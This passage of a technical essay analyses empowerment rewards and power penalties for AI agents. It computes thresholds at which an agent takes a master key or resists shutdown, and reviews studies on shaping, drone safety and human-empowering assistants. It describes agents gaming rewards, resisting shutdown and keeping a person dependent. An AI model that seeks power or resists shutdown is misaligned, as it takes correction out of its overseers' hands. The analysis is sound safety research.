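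He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people can still get much of what they want in the long run as long as they keep control of the future. The second is that agents realistically have a reason to take that control only if it makes them better able to pursue their own goals. If both are true, a penalty that makes gaining power unprofitable also removes the reason for causing a catastrophe. The designer doesn't have to describe human values, because the penalty depends only on what the agent itself can do.

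People could lose control without any single agent gaining much power. Turner's thesis describes a scenario in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and money and are hard to remove, until humanity has effectively lost control of the future. Each system might stay below any reasonable limit on its own power. The conjecture concerns only a single capable agent, so it doesn't cover such cases.

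The claim about motives has exceptions as well. An AI system that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without gaining anything. An agent whose goal was to harm people would need no other reason to harm them. Turner accepts both exceptions, so the conjecture is only that bad goals "tend" to cause catastrophes through power-seeking. A penalty on power can therefore, at best, make catastrophes less likely.

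Even where the motive is power, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The penalty of 158.8 for disabling the off-switch deterred the agent only because the whole task could yield a reward of at most 100. If the designer raises the task's reward from 1 a day to 10 without adjusting λ, the task can yield up to 1,000 and the agent will disable the switch. The penalty also applies only to changes in power, so an agent that already has a great deal of power can use it without further penalty.

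If the critics are right that few agents with flawed goals would seek dangerous amounts of power, the penalty prevents fewer catastrophes but still gets in the way of useful work. Turner acknowledges that it would hinder an agent with good goals as much as one with bad goals. In the master-key building, an agent that takes the key incurs a penalty of 6 whether it plans to put out a fire in a locked room or start one.

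## Putting the drive and the penalty in one objective

The objective that includes both terms is:

total reward = task reward + β × empowerment − λ × attainable-utility penalty

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this combined objective. Several groups have added empowerment to a task reward, and others have tested attainable-utility penalties without a built-in drive. The evidence therefore comes from these separate experiments and from calculations on cases like the master key.

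Both terms discourage the agent from losing abilities, and they conflict only when an action gives it abilities it would otherwise lack. Suppose the agent throws the key down a drain. Had it done nothing, it could have taken the key tomorrow and had 3 bits of empowerment a day from then on, for a total of 298β. Without the key it has 1 bit a day, or 100β in total. Throwing the key away therefore reduces its empowerment reward by 198β and adds a penalty of 594λ. If the agent switches itself off, it loses 298β and receives a penalty of 794λ.

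A decrease-only penalty would remove most of the conflict, because it would oppose the drive only when the agent had to give up some abilities to get others. But the drive gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which this penalty would not offset.

### What the weights decide

For now, this calculation ignores the task reward. If the agent receives β for each bit of empowerment every day, holding the key gives it 2 extra bits a day, worth 200β in total. Taking the key incurs a one-time penalty of 6λ, so the agent takes it whenever β is above 0.03λ. If the designer instead rewards only the increase in empowerment, on the day it happens, the key is worth 2β and the threshold rises to 3λ.

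In the variant with the off-switch, the agent can disable the switch on the first day and take the key on the second. It earns about 298β for one bit of empowerment on the first day and 3 bits a day afterwards. The two penalties total about 800λ, so the agent resists shutdown if β is above roughly 2.7λ.

| When the agent receives the drive's reward | It takes the key if β is above | It resists shutdown if β is above |
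|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.03λ | 2.7λ |
| Once, when its empowerment rises | 3λ | about 267λ |

The threshold of 0.03λ is so low because the reward recurs but the penalty applies only once. A designer could make the penalty recur too, by comparing the agent every day with one that had never acted. The penalty for holding the key would then be 600λ, and the threshold would return to 3λ. But under that baseline an agent has a reason to undo its good work, like the one that rescued a vase and put it back on the conveyor belt.

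With a daily reward and β between 0.03λ and 2.7λ, the agent takes the key but accepts shutdown. This range shifts when other values change. In the earlier case, where λ was 0.2 and the task was worth up to 100, the penalty of about 160 for staying on was enough to make the agent accept shutdown. Adding the drive makes staying on worth 100 + 300β, so the agent resists once β is above 0.2, which is only 1λ.

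The threshold for taking the key also depends on the discount rate, falling to 0.003λ at 0.999 and rising to 0.3λ at 0.9. The choice of sensor matters too. Suppose every room has a dial with 1,024 positions, which the agent can set and read. Its empowerment with the key rises from 3 bits to 13, and if the auxiliary rewards still concern only rooms, the threshold for resisting shutdown drops from 2.7λ to about 0.6λ. Adding the dials could therefore make an agent with β equal to λ start resisting shutdown.

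The result is favourable if the designer writes one auxiliary reward for every outcome the agent can distinguish. In a building with N rooms, the penalty for staying on is then 100N × λ, and the drive's reward for staying on is at most 100 log₂ N × β. N / log₂ N is never below 1.89 for a whole number of rooms above one, so with β below 1.89λ the drive alone would never be enough to make the agent resist shutdown. But the attainable-utility penalty was attractive because a handful of auxiliary rewards seemed to be enough. With a single reward for being on, the penalty for resisting is 100λ, and the threshold for β is 0.33λ.

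Trial and error doesn't determine the weights either. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 for their bonus and kept the highest one that still let the agent finish its task. Both methods use task performance to choose a single weight. With two weights, many pairs let the agent finish, including some that also make it collect every key in the building.

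### A drive that only guides learning

An older idea lets a designer add a drive without changing which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner, and traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of the wrong form. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe one such failure. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap without ever reaching the goal.

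The remedy is to give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the agent only for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every action in a state s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), from its Q-value, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make worse behaviour optimal in some environment.

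Suppose the potential in the master-key example is β times one-day empowerment, and the agent starts without the key. On the day it takes the key, it receives 0.99 × 3β − β = 1.97β. On every later day it receives 0.99 × 3β − 3β = −0.03β. The discounted total is −β. If it never takes the key, it receives −0.01β a day, which also adds up to −β with discounting. If it shuts down on the first day, it receives −β at once and nothing afterwards. The early reward for taking the key still signals that the key is worth having, but the later negative rewards cancel the advantage. The best policy therefore depends only on the task reward and the penalty. An agent with no work in the locked rooms should leave the key alone, and it has no more reason to resist shutdown than it would under the penalty alone.

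The penalty can't have the same form. Its purpose is to change which behaviour is best, and a potential-based penalty would cancel too.

The cancellation can be incomplete when a run has a fixed end. If the building closes after five days, the term γ⁵Φ(s₅) is left over. It equals 2.85β for an agent holding the key and 0.95β for one without it, so the agent has a reason to take the key before closing time. Forbes and colleagues describe an existing fix, which sets the potential to 0 at the final step.

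They also warn that their method for converting intrinsic rewards doesn't cover most empowerment rewards. The method requires that the reward for a step not depend on the agent's later actions, and practical empowerment rewards often do. Exact empowerment depends only on the state, so the original theorem covers it. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that vary with time. This should also allow for a neural network's changing estimates, if the network scores the state and not the agent's behaviour there.

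Their experiments used a novelty bonus in a grid world with a key and a locked door, where the agent had at most 640 steps to reach a goal. In the setting with the strongest bonus, an agent that received no bonus never learned the task. With the plain bonus, the agent needed 62.0 steps on average. The analysis shows that taking longer could increase the agent's reward, because it can collect more novelty bonuses on the way. Another version took back each bonus ten steps later, and that agent needed only 38.0 steps and learned in about a fifth of the time.

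The theorem establishes which behaviour is best, but the agent may still fail to find it. When Forbes and colleagues took back the whole bonus at the end of the run, the agent needed 51.2 steps. When they also left out a correction for the average bonus, the agent didn't learn the task at all, even though the theorem still applied.

A more serious problem is that experience overrides the effect of shaping. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different Q-values, so shaping only changes the learner's initial estimates. A designer who used empowerment this way to keep a robot away from places where it has little control would get no lasting protection.

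### Removing the drive after training

Another way to keep the drive out of the final objective is to use it only in pre-training. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world to seek high empowerment, then trained them further on the task reward alone. The researchers summed empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. At a horizon of 32 steps, the agent could reach most places from anywhere, so empowerment was nearly the same in every state and gave the agent little to learn from.

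Agents using the simpler learning algorithms learned tasks faster after this preparation than from scratch. Schneider and colleagues tested these algorithms on every possible goal in the grid, with 835 training runs for each. With PPO, a stronger and widely used algorithm, they found no clear improvement. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, kept both terms in the objective for simulated robots and reported better performance early in training but only competitive results at the end. If the drive helps mostly at the start, dropping it later may barely reduce performance.

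Schneider and colleagues also compared two kinds of preparation. One agent learned to go where its empowerment was highest. The other learned the behaviour used to calculate empowerment, which is to reach all the available outcomes equally often, without preferring states that offer more of them. The first learned later tasks faster, but the second still did better than an agent with no preparation. A designer worried about power-seeking might accept the slower method. In the building with the off-switch, the first agent learns to avoid shutdown, while the second practises it as one outcome among others. Taking the key on the first day keeps the agent on and opens all eight rooms that day, and doing nothing lets it be switched off. The second agent would choose equally among these nine outcomes, so it would end the day off one time in nine.

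The conflict remains during the first phase. An agent practising in a real building with β above 0.03λ would collect keys, so the designer would want to confine this phase to a simulation. The agent's later behaviour is less certain, because removing a reward doesn't automatically remove the habits it taught. In fact, the method works only because something from the first phase survives into the second. The agent could unlearn taking keys if the second phase penalizes it, but that phase won't correct a reluctance to be switched off if it never includes an off-switch.

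### Enough options, or too few

A designer may want to keep the drive permanently but limit it to a sufficient level of empowerment. A cap does this by rewarding β × min(E, f), where E is the agent's empowerment and f is the level that counts as enough. With f at 1 bit, the two open rooms already satisfy the drive, so the key adds nothing to its reward. The cap raises the threshold for resisting shutdown from 2.7λ to 7.9λ but doesn't remove it, because the agent still loses 1 bit for each day it is off. The cap has no effect if f is too high, and the drive may not lead the agent to a key its task requires if f is too low.

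The alternative to a capped drive is a floor, which gives no reward for options and subtracts β × max(f − E, 0) when the agent has too few. While the agent is on, the two rules differ only by a constant βf a day, so they rank places identically. But if all rewards stop when the agent is off, an agent with a capped drive loses reward by being shut down, while an agent above the floor loses nothing because it was already receiving 0. In the master-key example with a floor of 1 bit, the drive then has no effect on whether the agent takes the key or accepts shutdown.

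An agent stuck below the floor can have the opposite incentive, to switch itself off. Suppose it is locked in one room for good. It has 0 bits and loses β a day, or 100β in total, while the penalty for switching itself off is 100λ, because only one room's auxiliary reward is still attainable. If β is above λ, the agent has a reason to switch itself off. Counting the off state as 0 bits would remove that reason but would again give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

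Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a penalty on moves into states of low empowerment, which the designer would relax later in training. The proposal describes tests on a pendulum and a robot arm but gives only expected results. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, provide some evidence from a related design, which added weighted empowerment to a reward for reaching a goal. The short route to the goal led through a tunnel where the agent's controls worked less well, and the added term made the agent take a longer, safer route.

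Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, come closer to a floor. They multiply the task reward by a measure of the agent's room for manoeuvre:

reward = task reward × log(c × V)

V is the volume of space the agent could reach within a set time without a collision. They use volume because ordinary empowerment is infinite in a continuous world without noise, because even the tiniest difference counts as a separate outcome. The logarithm is negative when V is below 1/c, so the agent needs more room to keep it from going negative when c is smaller. They suggest setting the time to what the agent needs to stop from full speed. If the time is much longer, every simulated path may end in a crash, and if it is much shorter, V shows little about the danger ahead.

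They trained simulated drones to fly past an obstacle and tested them on 100 maps.

| Reward | Successful flights | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% | 6.56 seconds |
| c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 seconds |
| c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 seconds |
| c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 seconds |

With c at 1, the drone also spent 73% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle. Daubt and Redder report no significance tests and no comparison with other safety methods, so the drone might have done as well with an ordinary penalty for flying close to walls. The formula's logarithm also keeps rising with V, so the formula is not a pure floor, and the drone still gains from having more room than it needs.

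The attainable-utility penalty gives a robot no reason to step out of the path of a lorry, and stepping aside incurs the same penalty as disabling its off-switch. A floor on empowerment could supply that reason, because the drive would count destruction as 0 bits, but it would give the robot the same reason to prevent its off-switch from being used. The designer would have to exempt deliberate shutdown, and the agent would have to be able to tell it apart from an accident.

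Krakovna and colleagues came closest to combining the drive and the penalty when they tested their bonus for future tasks with and without a cap. The cap limited the bonus to what would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with the uncapped bonus interfered with the food in every episode, and an agent with the capped bonus never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the cap and 0.05 times with it. The cap didn't weaken the protection against side effects. In a puzzle where the agent could trap two boxes while collecting coins, it trapped both without a bonus and an average of 0.53 with the network's bonus, with or without the cap.

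These results concern attainable future tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues say they are unsure how to build an empowerment measure that avoids interference. Their cap also gives the agent no reward for new abilities, so it wouldn't help an agent find a key.

### Giving each term its own territory

The designer could also apply the two terms to different things. Empowerment counts only differences that the agent's sensor can detect, and the penalty counts only abilities that affect the auxiliary rewards. For example, a drone's drive might cover the positions it could reach within the next second, while its penalty covers doors, keys and files.

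In the master-key building, suppose the sensor used for the drive reports only which of eight positions the robot's arm is in. Having the key doesn't affect how well the agent can move its arm, so the drive no longer rewards taking the key, but the penalty of 6λ still applies. The conflict over shutdown remains, because a robot that is off can't move its arm. Staying on earns 300β from the drive and incurs a penalty of 794λ, so it scores higher than shutting down when β is above about 2.6λ.

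This works only if the parts are separate. The proposal to limit an agent's influence on most dimensions but not all had the same problem. If the drive's sensor also reports what the hand is holding, both the drive and the penalty apply to the key. Someone has to decide where the drive ends and the penalty begins for every object the robot might pick up.

### Counting only options that serve the task

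The last approach changes what counts as an option. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, calculate empowerment only over ways of acting that are good enough for the task:

goal-directed empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), subject to average Q(s, a) ≥ a chosen threshold

Here a is a sequence of actions, S is the state it leads to, and Q is the expected task reward from carrying out the sequence and then acting as well as possible. If the threshold is low, this is ordinary empowerment, but as the threshold rises to its highest possible value, only the best sequences count.

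Suppose the task in the master-key example rewards the agent for each day it spends in one particular open room. For a single day, we require the agent to end up in that room with some minimum probability. The remaining probability can go to the other rooms.

| Required chance of being in the right room | Empowerment with the key | Empowerment without the key | Gain from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
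| No requirement | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 50% | 2.40 bits | 1 bit | 1.40 bits |
| 90% | 0.75 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The stricter the requirement, the less the drive favours a key that the task doesn't need. It still favours the key at 90%, because the threshold applies to the average and so allows some useless trips. A 100% requirement removes both the conflict and the drive.

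Catenacci Volpi and Polani found the same trade-off in a small maze where the agent's moves sometimes went sideways. Without a goal, the agent had 1.93 bits of empowerment on average over two steps. As they gave the task more weight, its losses on the task and its empowerment both fell towards 0. At weights in between, the agent could keep its options open without completing the task. In a maze where the short route to the goal led through a tunnel, it stopped at the entrance when the task had a weight of 0.03 and one step inside at 0.04. At 0.17 it went through and reached the goal.

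They suggest that such caution helps when goals change. This resembles the case for the attainable-utility penalty, which is also meant to keep the agent able to serve a goal it doesn't have yet. They tested the idea in 10,000 simulated runs, moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. The cautious agent, which had taken a longer route around a tunnel, did no worse afterwards than an agent on the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. If the goal had not moved, the longer route would only have been a disadvantage.

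The two parts are also hard to make fully consistent, because the options that count and the agent's later behaviour depend on each other. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried recalculating each from the other, but the results kept oscillating. They therefore used Q-values for an agent that pursues only the task. The designer has to calculate those values before the method can start, so the method doesn't help if the agent can't find the reward.

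## Rewarding the human's empowerment instead of the agent's

The remedies so far all reward the agent, at least for a time, for its own options. A more radical change is to reward it for a person's options, so that it scores well when that person can bring about many different futures. The hope is that the agent then has no separate reason to collect keys or stay switched on.

### A channel that starts with the person

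Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states. The assisting machine is part of that channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write its policy as π(a_r | s), the probability that it takes action a_r in state s. If the person takes action a_h, the next state is s′ with probability

p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π(a_r | s) · P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

Here P describes how the world responds to both actions, and the sum covers everything the machine might do. For a single step, the person's empowerment is

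human empowerment(s) = max over p(a_h) of I(A_h ; S′ | s)

As before, the maximum depends on what the person could do, whether or not he does it. The machine can't choose his actions, but its policy π changes how much effect they have, and training selects for the policy that gives them the most effect.

Suppose a person works in the master-key building, and the key hangs too high for him to reach. Each morning a robot acts first, and then he picks a room.

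| What the robot does | The person's one-day empowerment |
|---|---|
| Leaves the key where it is | 1 bit (2 rooms) |
| Takes the key and keeps the doors locked | 1 bit (2 rooms) |
| Unlocks one door | 1.58 bits (3 rooms) |
| Keeps the key and opens any door he asks for | 3 bits (8 rooms) |
| Hands him the key | 3 bits (8 rooms) |
| Carries him to one room, whatever he does | 0 bits (1 room) |

In the last row, the robot may have guessed correctly which room he wanted. He would get there, but nothing he did would make any difference.

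Neither formula includes a goal. The robot needs to know which actions the person can take, how the building responds to them and what he can perceive, but it doesn't need to know which room he is trying to reach. If it opens any door on request, it helps him whichever of the eight he wants. An assistant that infers his goal first might help him faster, but it might also infer the wrong one.

### Three terms in place of three laws

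Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect its own existence, in that order of priority. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) objected that such laws depend on words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, and proposed replacing each law with a channel capacity.

| Term | Channel | Stands in for |
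|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | From the person's actions to the person's sensors | Protecting people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors | Obeying people |
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Protecting itself |

They illustrated human empowerment with a simulated laser beam that stops a person but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because he can then walk past. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross. His empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to him, because it is in his way.

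When the robot is too far away to affect the person, its position makes no difference to his empowerment, so rewarding his empowerment gives the robot no reason to return. Transfer empowerment provides a reason by rewarding the robot for being where the person's actions affect it. In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a set distance. Transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around him at about that distance, because he can stop the robot by stepping towards it. In another, the robot copies his movements whenever it can see him, so transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a clear view of him.

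Salge and Polani expect people to learn to steer such a robot with gestures, because it responds the same way each time. But it doesn't have to be obedient, since a robot that always turned left when told to turn right would score as well as one that turned right.

The objective still includes the robot's own empowerment, which can conflict with the transfer term. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's empowerment starts to fall in the same ring where transfer empowerment rises, because the person gains control over the robot's position as the robot loses it. The conflict disappears if the robot follows the person by choice, since the calculation of its empowerment assumes it could act otherwise. For the same amount of transfer empowerment, the combined objective therefore scores a robot that chooses to comply higher than one that people can force to stop.

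Salge and Polani think that strictly ranking the three terms, as Asimov ranks his laws, would fail because some small gain in human empowerment is almost always available, so the robot would never get to the other two. A weighted sum avoids this, but the designer has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that with a long enough horizon, human empowerment alone would produce all three behaviours, because a broken or distant robot can't protect anybody's options later. If they are right, a robot without the term for its own empowerment would still have a reason to preserve itself.

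They also acknowledge two limits. A short horizon suits a robot that has to stop a bullet or stay out of the way, but it can't justify restrictions whose benefits come slowly, such as environmental laws. The designer also has to choose which of the person's senses to model, and that choice determines which abilities the robot will protect. For example, a robot that models only where the person can go has no reason to protect their ability to read.

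### Companions and adversaries in games

A game companion had already put a similar mixture to work. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a computer-controlled character that accompanies a player through a dungeon. It looks two moves ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

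Here the transfer term runs in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to what the player perceives. The weights were chosen by experimentation. Without any instruction about enemies, the companion shot those about to kill the player. When enemies threatened both characters, it first got itself out of danger, while the player lost some health he could spare, and then killed the attackers.

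We can apply the same weights to the master key, leaving out the transfer term. Suppose only the key's holder can enter the locked rooms. If the robot holds it, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. If the person holds it, the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7, so the robot would give him the key. But if the robot can keep the key and open doors on request, both have 3 bits and the total is 2.1. The robot would then keep the key, because its own empowerment counts in the objective.

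In a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge described two early faults of the companion. It treated the player as a threat, because its model had him acting at random, so he might shoot it at any moment. The researchers fixed this by having it assume that he would never do anything that removed its empowerment. The companion also shot the player now and then. An injury affected its score only if it reduced the player's options within two moves, and losing one of ten health points did not. They fixed this by making lost health weaken the player's actions.

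Reversing the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment turns the companion into an enemy. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) set this weight to −0.5, with 0.5 for the character's own empowerment and 0.1 for the transfer term. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character stood in the player's way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

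They then also let the agent heal the player. It still pushed him in, but when he was close to death it healed him just enough to keep him alive, leaving him too little health to reach the platform. The agent could still control a living, helpless player, which added to its own empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on the agent's own empowerment, it let him die. The study was qualitative and covered a handful of scenarios, but it shows that rewarding an agent for its own empowerment can give it a reason to keep somebody dependent.

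### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, dropped the robot's own term and tested human empowerment as a general method of assistance:

total reward = general reward + c × human empowerment

The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, which don't depend on what the person wants. The paper contrasts a robot that clears heavy objects from a hallway so that a person can walk down it with one that picks him up and carries him.

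In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and an assistant that didn't know his destination could move the blocks. The test compared this assistant with others that inferred the destination from his movements, over 100 random destinations. The table gives the share of runs in which he arrived and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those runs.

| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
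|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes human empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximizes a quick substitute for it | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference was best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the true destination. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment method avoided this, but the trip was slower.

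Du and colleagues needed the quick substitute because calculating empowerment took too long with a real person at the controls. It simulates random actions from the present state and measures how widely the end states vary. It captures the variety of outcomes but not whether anybody controls which one occurs, so a building where a faulty lift takes people to random rooms would score as high as one where they choose the room. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute relies on noise being the same everywhere.

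They used the substitute in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received the bonus. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

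The bonus taught the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to aim. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because hovering keeps many end states within reach. The players agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also gave it a higher score for how much control they had (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The better landings are therefore firmer evidence that the bonus helped than the players' ratings of their control.

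### From what people could do to what they do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant to maximize a person's effective empowerment, the influence he actually exerts. The objective is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at step t and s⁺ is a state at some random later time, with nearer times more likely. If he divides his days equally between the two open rooms, his score over one day is 1 bit even when all eight doors are open. The assistant therefore gets no reward for opening rooms he never uses. That saves it from pointless work, but a room he would love and has never been able to enter counts for nothing until he tries it.

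The practical gain is that the assistant can estimate this quantity from experience, without a model of the world. It trains three neural networks. One encodes the present state together with both agents' actions, another encodes it without the person's action, and the third encodes later states. Training makes the codes match when a later state really followed from the present one, and differ when it came from somewhere else. The difference between the two matches estimates

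log [ p(later state | present state, person's action) / p(later state | present state) ]

and the assistant receives this as its reward. For example, if a person is equally likely to choose any of eight open rooms and his action settles which one, the probability rises from 1/8 to 1 and the reward is 3 bits.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this objective and how well people do:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

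The average is over the different rewards the person might be pursuing, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions over worse ones. If β is 5.4, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.25, and 0.64 guarantees at least 0.4. For a given level of empowerment, the guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably, because their β is higher.

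The theorem assumes that no kind of reward is more likely than another, that every state remains reachable, and that the discount rate is close enough to 1. The first assumption resembles the one behind the bound that Ji and colleagues proved, and has the same weakness. The third makes the time horizon so long that a single action no longer affects where the person ends up, and is informative only because it reveals what he is pursuing. The theorem is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the idea that more control over the near future brings more reward.

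The first experiments used the trapped person in the grid. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant moving at random. The next experiments used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and a program trained to imitate human players played the person's role.

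| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The rival methods were weak, since none clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen. The new method earned 21% to 40% more than the random assistant. In one game, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to the partner's pot gave the partner's action more effect.

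The method requires observing the person's actions, which is harder in a kitchen than in a game. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score by doing so, without helping anyone. They note that someone could easily reverse the sign of the reward, as with the dungeon character, and use the method to handicap political opponents.

### Finishing the predictable part of a program

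*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These models often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the model to write what is obvious and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

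The training data are finished programs. The method cuts each one at a random point and asks a language model how probable the actual continuation is. It keeps the largest number i of tokens (words or pieces of words) for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

or, equivalently, for which the whole continuation has a probability above 2^(−η). With η at 0.32, the cut-off is 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46, so the tool learns to write three tokens and stop. In the building, this would be a robot that walks a person down a corridor with no doors and halts at the junction.

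A predictable action can't carry much information, so the programmer gains almost no influence over the program by typing a token that anybody could have guessed. The uncertainty about the next token is an upper limit on his effective empowerment, and the method estimates this limit from the one token that appears in the data. The link to empowerment is loose, because a variable's name may be hard to predict, and so count as a decision, even though it makes no difference to what the program does. The method also doesn't calculate how much the tool's suggestions add to the programmer's later influence.

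Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with one language model (Gemma-3-27B) simulating the programmer and three smaller ones as assistants. The simulated programmer solved more problems with Empower than with any alternative, including untrained models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the best alternative.

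Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One was trained with Empower, at a much looser cut-off of about 6%. The other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
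| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference has a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven of the 18 participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. They deleted 26% less text per accepted suggestion, but the suggestions were 47% shorter. A comparison with an assistant that just made fewer and shorter suggestions would show how much of the preference depends on where Empower ends its suggestions.

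### Help to one person on short tasks

In the studies by Du, Myers, Ellis and their colleagues, the assistant helped one person, or a program simulating one, with a task that took minutes. They measured arrivals, landings, game scores, solved problems and opinions of the help. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity leaves out people's mistakes, whether they reach their goals and how to weigh one person against another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) raises the problem of harm to bystanders.

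None of the three studies measured how much power the assistant itself had. In *Lunar Lander*, the player and the copilot steered the same craft, so anything that made it easier to control helped both. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a general power-seeker, but argue that their method avoids this by focusing on collaboration. Their results can't test that argument, because a tool that completes lines of code has little power to gain. In the master-key building, measuring the person's success wouldn't be enough to test it either, because he has 3 bits of empowerment whether the robot hands him the key or keeps it and opens every door he asks for.

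## Options people cannot use and people who lose out

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment helps him only if the added options include things he wants and knows how to get. The definition of empowerment guarantees neither, because it counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they matter to him. It also doesn't account for the effects on anyone else.

### Nine bits of useless switches

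Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which the assistant with the highest score is no help. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one particular room. The hall also has a board of seven switches that control nothing. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches respond to him, but not both, and he has three steps to act.

If the switches work, he has eight distinguishable actions at each step, because he can flip any one of the seven or leave them all alone. Three steps give 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. If the doors work, he can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes his empowerment therefore gives him the switches, and he never enters any of the rooms.

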